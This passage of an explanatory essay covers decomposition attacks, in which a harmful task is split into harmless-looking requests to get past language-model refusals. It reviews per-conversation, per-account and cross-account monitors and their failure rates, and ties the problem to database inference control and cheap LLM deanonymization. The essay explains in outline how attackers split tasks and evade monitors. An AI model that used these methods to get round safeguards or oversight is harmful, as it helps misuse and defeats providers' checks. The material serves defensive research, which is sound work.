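The comparison with open models is less clear, even within Jones and colleagues' study. Mixtral, a weak model, succeeded in 25% of cases alone and only 31% with the best strong partner, while Mistral 7B rose from 24% to 50%. A weak model's success rate alone doesn't predict how much it will gain from a strong one.

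DecompBench included one model with its refusals removed, a small Llama 3.1, which completed none of the 253 whole tasks. This shows that the tasks require skill, but a small model is a poor guide to what open models can do. GLM-5.3, one of the six agents in the table's first two rows, is a large open model, and Jones and colleagues point out that users can remove an open model's refusal training. Someone with the computers to run an unrestricted GLM-5.3 might not need to divide the task. DecompBench did not test that case.

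Closed models have nevertheless offered capabilities that open models lacked. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, even after researchers had trained it for harmful uses, performed worse on average than the company's closed model o3. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on a closed model's harmless answers removed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. This is good evidence that permitted answers can contain something an open model lacks, though the gap between open and closed models changes with each release.

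Evidence from real attackers is mixed. Cisco Talos saw one hacker abandon a restricted model for an unrestricted one, which completed the task. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos logs used "mostly closed AI models". But many of those logs came from programs such as Claude Code and Gemini, so people who used only open models were less likely to appear.

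The fair comparison for an agent is the best open agent the attackers could have run themselves, rather than a search engine, because much of an agent's help is labour. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, which it could have found without a model. But Anthropic estimates that its model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at speeds no human team could match.

Better open agents would reduce an attacker's need for a closed model, but they might also make better use of the closed model's answers. When Jones and colleagues paired Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2, the success rate rose from 4% with the 13B version to 43% with the 70B version.

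Refusals still hinder people who get around them. Brown and colleagues found that splitting a question made the results worse when the model would have answered it directly. The user also has to supply the structure *S*, or find a model that can. In the Talos logs, novices who used AI built crude tools that they struggled to improve, while skilled hackers built sophisticated ones. Permitted answers may therefore be most useful to people who already know how to combine them.

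## Monitoring across requests, 2025–2026

Filters that check one request at a time let most split requests through, so researchers have built stateful safeguards, usually called monitors. Most monitors group requests that may belong together, keep a running record of each group, and judge the group as a whole. They then block the latest request or escalate the case to a slower, more careful check, such as a stronger model or a human reviewer.

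Suppose the tutoring service gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and refuses anything above 0.7. The student's three questions score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so a stateless filter answers them all. A monitor that adds up the scores in a group reaches 0.8 at the third question and refuses it. But the monitor also refuses an honest student who asks the same three questions, and it misses the cheating student if the questions end up in three different groups.

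A monitor can group requests by conversation, by account, or by content across all of a provider's traffic. The history files of LOCK Data Views were an early record of this kind, but an administrator had already specified what to protect. A monitor for a language model has to estimate the purpose of a series of requests written in ordinary language.

### Within one conversation

In 2025 Chen Yueh-Han and five colleagues published a sequential monitor, in which an inexpensive model rereads a conversation after each new request and judges whether the requests together serve a harmful goal. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes several successors. One, TurnGate, also reads the answer the assistant is about to give, and blocks the conversation at the earliest point where an answer would enable harm. The paper also cites an analysis showing that a monitor can't simply average the risk of each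 turn. If nine turns score 0.1 and the tenth scores 1, the average is only 0.19.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 versions of such monitors, including the one from 2025. For split requests, it used 582 harmful tasks, each divided into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. A model played an agent carrying out the requests and simulated the agent's tools.

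They scored the timing of each alarm as well as whether it came at all. Their "harm window" runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completes the goal. An alarm after the window is too late to prevent the harm, and an alarm before it interrupts an agent that hasn't yet done anything wrong. The table shows results for one monitoring model, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations:

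| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations caught | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| What all the requests add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model has picked out | 93% | 50% |
| The harmful goal, using a 2025 prompt by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | 94% | 14% |

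Reading the whole conversation clearly helps, but a monitor that read only the latest message caught 78%, so many of these tasks could be detected from a single step. The single-request filters in DecompBench passed about 97% of the parts, so the tasks here were probably easier to detect than those in DecompBench.

Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found only one that came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. Many of the others came at preparatory steps. A human reviewer might find such early warnings useful, but a system that blocked automatically would stop a lot of work too soon.

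When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, but a refused request is still useful evidence for a provider deciding which users to watch.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for automatic blocking. Suppose 100 of a provider's million daily conversations are attacks. A monitor that catches 95% of the attacks raises 95 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct.

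A monitor may do better if it reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a model that read the text. Running it on an extra processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6%. However, this classifier also works within a single interaction, so if a student opened three conversations, it would assess each one without information from the others.

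### One account at a time

The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues links all the conversations on one account. It measures how much a guarded model helps an attacker, and whether the provider can detect the attacker. The added help on a set of tasks *T* is

Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

where *r*(attack) is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong, guarded model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone.

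The researchers needed questions that the weak model got wrong, the strong model refused, and strong models without safeguards could answer. About 1% of their machine-written candidates met all three conditions, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity. They had no answer key, so they counted an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it.

The weak model did little better than guessing on the biology questions. GPT-5 refused nearly all of them when asked directly and scored 1.3%. Splitting the questions raised the score to 50.6%, while the best of the other attacks reached 18.7%. An attacker who already had a good open model gained much less. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, and 85% with Gemini 2.5's. The gain in cybersecurity was also smaller, partly because models refused fewer of those questions.

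Brown and colleagues measured detection with AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A standard filter scored 0.60 on single parts of split questions and 0.71 on ordinary attempts to trick the model. After training on examples of each, it scored 0.76 on the single parts and 0.89 on the ordinary attempts.

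Their account monitor keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and gives them to a model to judge together. If it kept the latest 30 instead, a busy user's early requests would soon drop out of the record. The monitor raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small judging model, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one.

These scores don't reflect the account monitor's many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 90% of harmful cases, 81% to 87% of its alarms were false. When only one in 1,000 of an attacker's requests was harmful, 86% of the account monitor's alarms were false, compared with 99.7% of the single-request filter's. A provider could use such a monitor to choose accounts for review, but if it banned every account the monitor flagged, most of the people it banned would be innocent.

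### Across accounts

An account monitor fails if the student uses three accounts. Some of the same researchers therefore built a monitor that groups requests by content, whoever sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe how it handles each new request:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. A second program converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
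3. The monitor compares this list with the average of each existing group, then adds the request to the closest group or starts a new one.
4. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set limit, or the request is very suspicious by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to allow the request.

The monitor compares averages, so if 100,000 past conversations form 500 groups, it makes 500 comparisons instead of 100,000. The language model in the last step is slow, but the monitor rarely calls it, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

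The researchers tested the monitor on problems from hacking competitions, which they treated as forbidden for the purposes of the experiment. A weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several GPT-5.2 agents that did not know the overall goal. The open model solved none of the problems alone, but 37% to 40% with the agents. The researchers then hid these attacks in a large volume of ordinary traffic:

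| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters because an attack counts as caught even if the monitor blocks only its last step. But detection fell as ordinary traffic grew, and a large provider would probably have far more than 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one. Even in this test, with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 ordinary ones, the monitor wrongly blocked about 400 ordinary conversations, or 1.5% of them.

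Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names, and the researchers used the results to improve the design. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary attempts to trick the model, because people tried variants of the same approach under different names. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem. It works best when the parts of an attack resemble each other and there isn't too much other traffic.

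Parts of the same plan may have little in common, however. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to give parts of the same harmful goal similar lists of numbers, even when the parts concern different subjects. They trained it on thousands of harmful goals that other models had split up. TwinGate uses no account information. If a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the request's numbers are close enough to those of any previous request from anyone.

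TwinGate blocked at least one part of 77% of the harmful goals, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That is by far the lowest false-alarm rate of these monitors, though it could still mean up to 2,000 wrong refusals per million harmless requests. On average, the first block came at the second or third part, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring three similar earlier requests instead of one reduced the share of goals caught to 51%. The test goals were new to TwinGate, but the same three models had split the goals in both the training and test data, so it might do worse against people who divide a task differently.

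*Magnet* (2026) proposes that monitors should track what each user has become able to do instead of judging the intent of each session. For the exam question, the tutor would note that a student already had two of the three results and withhold the third. This resembles the accounting that Motro and colleagues proposed in 1994, but the provider would need to know which results are harmful in combination.

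### Two worlds with the same record

In August 2026, Sun (who also led the work on TwinGate) and colleagues showed that no monitor can solve the problem from the record of requests alone. Suppose three accounts, which the tutoring service can't connect, each ask one of the three questions. The accounts might all belong to the student who is cheating, or to three students who have never met and are each revising a different topic. The wording, order, timing and account details are exactly the same in both cases.

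The monitor gets the same first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. The record is therefore also the same when the second and third requests arrive. (If the monitor makes random choices, the argument assumes the same random numbers in both worlds.) Answering all three questions lets the cheat succeed in one world, and refusing any of them turns away an honest student in the other. Refusing everything would prevent the cheating, but it still wouldn't distinguish the two worlds.

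A more capable monitor has the same limit. Sun and colleagues prove that the limit applies to anything the service computes from the requests, including the model's draft answers and its activations. A classifier like Alfano's might identify a request's purpose much more accurately, but two people can want the same answer for different reasons, and the activations don't show who will receive it afterwards.

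They also work out what blocking requires without this knowledge. To be safe however users might pool their answers, the service has to refuse at least one request from every set that would complete a harmful task. Choosing which requests to refuse is the hitting set problem from the work on multilevel databases. If honest users want the same answers, some of them will be refused too.

Suppose 20 honest students ask where the graphs cross, nine ask for the area under the line, and 15 ask for the area under the parabola. The cheat asks each question once, and the service can't distinguish the cheat's requests from the others. The cheapest way to stop the cheat is to refuse everyone who asks about the line, at a cost of nine honest refusals. If the service can't afford nine, it can apply this rule only some of the time, chosen at random. The cheat's best-case chance of success is then

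1 − *B*/*D*

where *B* is the average number of honest refusals the service accepts and *D* is the number needed for full protection, here nine. With three refusals, the cheat succeeds two times in three. If the service accepts refusals for only 1% of the 44 honest requests, *B* is 0.44 and the cheat succeeds about 95% of the time.

Account histories can improve these odds. If the honest students have used their accounts for months and the cheat's accounts are all new, the service can refuse the new accounts and hardly inconvenience the honest students. This fails if many honest students are also new. It also fails if attackers can keep trying after a refusal, because they see which requests get through, but the service never finds out whether a refusal was correct. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, no monitor reliably stopped such attacks while keeping refusals of honest requests within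 the limits the researchers had set.

The proof describes an attacker whose accounts can't be connected. But the people who tested the cross-account monitor left traces by repeating themselves, and real attackers may do the same. Sun and colleagues also had to construct their honest traffic, because there are no public data on who pools answers or how often honest users ask for the same pieces. It therefore remains uncertain how much monitoring real traffic would affect honest users.

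They suggest measures other than examining the record of requests. A service could get evidence about who is behind an account from reliable identity checks, payment details or a user's reputation. It could limit how fast new accounts can make requests, or find out from a trusted source where answers go and what people do with them. It could also make answers harder to combine by restricting an agent's tools, running its work in an isolated environment, or authorizing each user only for particular tasks.

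### Identity checks, vetted users and shared records

Providers already link accounts when they investigate attacks. Investigating the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic combined evidence from separate sessions and banned the accounts involved. Such an investigation can use far more evidence than an automatic monitor, but the attackers may get what they want before it is finished.

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its developer interface. Brown and colleagues point out that attackers who switch accounts need new payment and verification details each time, and that the switching may look unusual. They suggest that providers could also use the checks that banks must make on their customers. These measures would not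 stop several people with genuine accounts from sharing the answers they receive.

Identity checks reduce privacy because they attach a person's name to everything they ask, including questions about their health or their employer. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as an alternative. A suitable credential would let a user prove that they had passed an identity check, or had not already opened another account, without revealing who they were. The provider could then limit each person to one account without collecting names.

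Providers can also reserve the most sensitive help for users they have vetted. A security company might get answers about software flaws that an anonymous user would not. Brown and colleagues also vet people who want access to their harmful questions. Applicants must explain their research, name their institution, describe how they will store the data, and promise not to pass it on. With vetting, a strict monitor would turn away fewer honest specialists, but vetting favours people with a recognized employer over students and independent researchers. A vetted user can also share the answers.

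Every monitor that works across accounts also needs stored records. As with LOCK's history files, someone has to decide how long to keep them, and the longer a provider keeps them, the more people a leak or court order could expose. TwinGate needs to store only lists of numbers and past decisions, while the clustering monitor keeps suspicious conversations so that a model can read them alongside other customers' conversations. Pramod and colleagues call monitors a form of surveillance and warn that false alarms may send honest users' conversations to human reviewers.

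A provider's records don't include what a user asked other providers' models. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the attacker got different parts of a task from different models, so two competing companies might each hold half of the evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse they have discovered, which can help other companies recognize a similar campaign later. To catch a campaign in progress, companies would have to share information about accounts or requests in real time. Each company's competitors would then be observing its customers too, and an innocent person flagged by mistake at one company could lose access to all of them.

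Some misuse leaves no reliable record with any provider. An attacker could buy access to a model through a reseller. A reseller's account can mix requests from many buyers, and one buyer can use several resellers, so the provider learns little from the account name about who sent a request. People who run an open model on their own computers don't send requests to a provider.

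## Which database controls carry over to language models

Several writers on language models have compared the two fields. In 2024 Glukhov and colleagues likened filters on single answers to the early practice of removing names from data before publication. That practice failed because a combination of a few ordinary characteristics could still identify a person, and readers could look up the rest elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues hoped that AI safety would change as data protection had with differential privacy. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) finds the same problem in AI agents that combine permitted data, traces it to statistical databases and classified information, and calls it "genuinely unsolved in the general case".

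These comparisons are more useful for understanding the problem than for solving it. Database researchers had six main ways to limit what users could combine: raising the classification labels on the pieces, protecting the link between them, capping how many a user collected, auditing past queries, adding noise to answers, or clearing every user for everything. Each depended on conditions that a language model service often doesn't meet.

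### Raising labels and protecting links

An administrator can close an inference channel by raising the classification label on the data that lead to the secret, provided that somebody has identified those data and few users with low clearance need them. Hiding a parking zone, for example, inconveniences few users. An AI provider could likewise have its model refuse one piece of every harmful task, but the pieces are often ordinary knowledge, such as how to find the area under a curve, and nobody has a complete list of harmful tasks.

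Sun and colleagues calculated how many honest requests a provider would have to refuse if it did have such a list. They divided 91 test tasks into 365 pieces and collected honest requests for the same pieces. Even with hindsight about who would ask for what, the provider would have had to refuse at least 17% of those honest requests to protect every task. Requests for anything else would have been unaffected. A refused piece may also be in a textbook, so this control best suits pieces that few honest people want and that are hard to find elsewhere.

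If a database hides only the link between two pieces of data, everyone can still see both pieces. A company can publish its 500 employees' names and their 500 salaries and hide only which salary belongs to whom. This works because the link is arbitrary. A salary of $52,000 gives no hint that it is Ann's, so a user who has the two lists and no other clue has one chance in 500 of picking her row in the salary list.

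The link between the parts of a harmful task is usually a method for combining them, which people can often work out. Suppose a student has both areas, 7.5 and 3, but doesn't know what to do with them, and the exam offers eight options from 1.5 to 12. Adding gives 10.5 and subtracting gives 4.5, which are both options, while multiplying and dividing give 22.5 and 2.5, which aren't. The student has an even chance of guessing right without understanding the problem, and a sketch of the two graphs would show which answer is correct. Attackers can often check their guesses too, by running a program to see if it works, whereas a database user who matches the wrong salary to Ann gets no sign of the mistake.

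A user who can't find the method may have a weaker, unrestricted model that can. In hacking tests by Brown and colleagues, an open model directed stronger agents. The provider of the stronger model can refuse to plan the task or combine the answers, but it doesn't control the weaker model. Withholding the plan therefore stops only people who lack both the skill and a model that can plan, and fewer people will lack both as open models improve.

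Database controls on combining data still work when the data is combined inside a system that somebody controls. For example, if a company's agent can read both the staff list and the salary list, the company can forbid any result that draws on both, much as a multilevel database gives a result the highest label among its sources. *Authorization Propagation* recommends recording the data behind each result and setting rules for which data an agent may combine. It reports that PCAS, a monitor that tracks these dependencies, raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, points out that agents can also combine data through their messages to each other, so the record has to follow the data from one agent to the next. These controls do not cover what a person does with the answers afterwards.

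### Counting and auditing

A cap on quantity works only when there are units to count and the secret depends on having many of them, as with directory entries. The tasks in DecompBench had only about six parts each, and many honest users send more requests than that in an afternoon, so a cap low enough to stop an attacker would make the service useless. Clifton (1996), writing about data mining, noted that researchers could limit access to a collection but didn't know how much access was too much. Caps make more sense for harm that grows with volume, such as sending fraudulent messages or probing thousands of computers.

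Auditing requires a way to tell when the answers together reveal a secret. The audit expert of 1982 could calculate this because sums of salaries obey exact equations, but a language model has to judge it from the meaning of the requests. Sun and colleagues gave a model requests already grouped into small sets and asked whether each set completed a harmful task. Its AUC was 0.76, and to catch every set that did, it had to wrongly flag 48% of the others. Most of their methods were far better at recognizing a request for a single piece of a harmful task, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99.

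Auditing also works better when users have something to lose. Ashby and colleagues note that people can go to prison for revealing classified information to someone without a clearance, and that employees can lose their jobs for breaking a lesser need-to-know rule. A language model user who has just opened an account under a false name risks losing only that account.

### Why noise protects people and not dangerous knowledge

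Noise can protect privacy in statistics because a useful answer barely depends on any one person. If a company has 10,000 employees and caps each salary at $200,000 before averaging, one person can move the average by at most $20. The company can therefore hide each person's contribution with noise that barely changes the result.

Random errors can hide one person's record among many in a database, but a language model's answer to a technical question doesn't combine many people's records. To keep the cheating student from telling 4.5 from the neighbouring options, 3 and 6, the tutor would have to add random errors of about 1.5 to the areas. But the area under the parabola is 3, so an honest student who asks for it would get an answer that is off by about half. Both students want the same number, so the tutor can't make it less accurate for only one of them.

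Better-designed noise wouldn't solve this problem. Differential privacy hides facts about individuals but deliberately lets general facts through, such as the link between smoking and cancer. Dangerous knowledge is mostly general. How a disease spreads or why a program fails doesn't depend on whose records are in a database. Clifton described a similar case in data mining, where the aim was to let people see individual records but prevent them from finding patterns in the whole, which Clifton called "exactly the opposite" of the aim in statistical databases.

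Glukhov and colleagues' theorem on usefulness leaves room for something like a cover story. A system may be able to give more useful answers if they also make the attacker more confident of a wrong but harmless conclusion. But a database can limit its cover story to users without a clearance, while a provider that can't identify the attackers would also mislead honest users. Attackers could also test the answer or compare it with another model's. Noise is still suitable when a model answers from people's records, because it serves the same purpose there as in a database.

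### One disclosure budget for everyone

A language model service could guard against users pooling their answers by setting a single budget for all of them, as a publisher of statistics can. Suppose the tutor's provider gives out, across all users, at most two of the three answers that together solve the exam question. The cheating student then gains nothing by opening more accounts or recruiting friends.

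But honest students would soon use up the budget, even though repeated answers don't count against it because they release nothing new. In the earlier example, 15 honest students want the area under the parabola. Once the tutor has answered one question about the crossing points and one about the line, the budget is gone and the tutor must refuse all 15. If the provider had chosen at the start to withhold the area under the line, the tutor would have refused nine honest students.

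A shared budget therefore becomes a permanent list of refused pieces. This has the same effect as raising labels, except that the order of the requests determines which pieces are on the list. Sun and colleagues tested an ideal version with an exact record of every piece the service had released to anyone. It stopped all the attacks but refused 22% to 25% of honest requests for the pieces, compared with the 17% refused when refusals were chosen with hindsight. With a separate exact record for each account, it refused no honest requests but stopped none of the attacks that used new accounts.

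Unlike a census office, a language model service can't publish once and then stop. The provider could reset the budget every month, but an attacker could wait for each reset and combine the new answers with what they had already learned.

*PlanTwin* (2026) applies a budget to a smaller problem, where it fits better. The system limits what a cloud model learns about a user's private data while the model plans work for the user's agent. Each detail has a score based on how much it could help to identify an object, and a gatekeeper blocks any release that would push the object's total over a threshold. Suppose a document's type scores 1, its date 2 and its exact title 4, and the threshold is 5. The cloud model can have the title and the type, but not the date as well. PlanTwin's designers don't present this as a full information-theoretic guarantee, but they can list the details of each object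 and count everything the cloud model has received, which the tutor's provider can't do for the public.

### Clearing every user

An organization could clear all its staff because it had chosen them and could investigate them. A public language model service would have to investigate every customer, and many would switch to another service or an open model. Customers who passed would also have access to far more than they needed.

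Vetting a limited group is more realistic, and it fits the access controls that Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023, which treat some users and sources as trusted. The provider meets the old condition for this group because it knows who the users are and can hold them to an agreement. Like a clearance, vetting assesses whether a person is trustworthy but doesn't limit what that person can combine.

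### What each field has that the other lacks

Database owners usually had a definite secret to protect, even if some agencies struggled to say what it was, but an AI provider that wants to prevent "serious harm" has to cover tasks nobody has thought of yet. A program can search a finite set of tables for routes to a secret, as Marks proposed. A language model composes new answers on request, so there is no complete list of answers to search.

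The users also differ. Ashby and colleagues worried mainly about insiders, and they distinguished their subject from operations security, which tries to stop outsiders from working out secrets from unclassified clues. A provider that lets anyone open an account faces a problem closer to operations security, because its adversaries are strangers and it sees only part of what they do.

However, providers often have more evidence of a user's purpose than database owners had. A database query specifies which records a user wants, but not why. People often tell a language model what they are working on, paste in their files and explain what went wrong, so a monitor can look for their purpose in what they write. This works less well on people who split a harmful request, because they usually hide their purpose, though their wording and the order of their requests may still reveal it.

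Harm from a language model also often requires further action, whereas a company has lost its secret as soon as a database user works out Ann's salary. Someone who has learned how to carry out an attack may still need materials, money or access to a target, and each of these gives other people a chance to stop them. If an agent is carrying out the attack, its provider may be able to interrupt it partway through. Splitting the attack weakens this advantage too. Brown and colleagues found that an ordinary monitor typically caught attacks within one conversation while the agent was still gaining access, but attacks spread across accounts could get almost to the end.

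Making an attack slower or harder may be enough to prevent some kinds of harm. An agency may have to protect an informant's name for decades, but a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people install the patch. A control that delays an attacker by two weeks could therefore prevent the attack. It would do much less against someone trying to build a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because the knowledge needed to build it would still be dangerous years later.

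Some database researchers accepted partial protection on similar grounds. In Burns's workshop volume, Sushil Jajodia describes an aircraft whose destination is secret. The amount of fuel it needs is a clue, but many destinations require the same amount, and clearing everyone who fuels aircraft to the Secret level would be a nuisance. Jajodia therefore suggests that a trusted user copy the fuel figures into a separate table and give that table a lower label. An AI provider can reason the same way about knowledge that serves many harmless projects for every harmful one. In both cases, the judgment may be wrong if the user has other clues that narrow the possibilities.

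### When inference becomes cheap

Much of the older work assumed that reasoning was slow and laborious. Garvey's 1991 proposal depended on this. It scored each assumption and reasoning step by the effort involved, and treated an inference channel as safer the more work it required.

Suppose each step takes 1 unit of effort, obtaining each outside fact takes 5, and the administrator leaves open any channel that requires more than 12. A channel with four steps and two outside facts requires 14 units, so it stays open. A language model can take the steps in seconds and may already contain the facts. If it reduces the effort to 0.5 units per step and 1 per fact, the same channel requires only 4 units, which is below the administrator's threshold.

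Garvey and colleagues suggested weighting a fact by how likely a particular user was to know it. By that measure, Ulam's mention of Canopus was dangerous in a letter to an astronomer but fairly safe in a letter to almost anyone else. Now any reader can ask a language model where the star is visible, so the administrator can no longer assume that only specialists have specialist knowledge.

Clifton warned in 1996 that data mining would automate inference, and added that a pattern could do damage without being strictly true. A rule that holds only 25% of the time may be useful to a company's competitors, but methods that search for valid proofs would miss it.

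Recent experiments show that such inference has become cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities. An agent with web search then identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might have needed hours. If an investigator charged $200 per person, $2,000 would pay for attempts to identify ten people, compared with 500 to 2,000 people at the agent's prices.

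The 67% probably overstates the risk to the average user, because people who link their real identities take less care to stay anonymous. In a more realistic test, on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists it tried, as far as the researchers could verify by hand. Another researcher had already identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same interviews by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks to get past a model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues stress that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also recognize, and that the main change is the cost.

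*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that assembled personal profiles from little more than a name and an employer. The profiles were over 90% accurate, and each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. One of the paper's examples works much like the XYZ case. A student posts an email accepting their first paper at a conference, with the personal details hidden. Another post mentions food near campus and shows the student's city, which has only one university. The conference's public list of papers then supplies the name. Each item is harmless alone, and none of them reveals by itself who wrote the posts.

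*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks from language models, cautions that many earlier experiments used clean, selected text and looked for a fixed list of facts, such as age and location. Real posts contain much more irrelevant material. The newer experiments on real people address part of this criticism, but researchers still know little about how often anyone uses these methods outside a study.

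Defenders can also use language models to find what a text reveals. For example, a censor who knew no astronomy could now use a model to check Ulam's letter before it went out. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a program that infers facts such as age, income and occupation from people's posts, with a success rate of about 85% to 87% on two benchmarks. It also identifies the posts behind each inference. Removing those posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random, so a person could hide a few revealing posts and leave the rest. DISSECT did something similar for database designers, but only for tables whose connections it could follow.

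A database administrator can stop further access to data through the system by raising its security label, but public posts are harder to hide because they may already have been copied. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that search tools based on language models often kept showing personal profiles after people had deleted the original posts.
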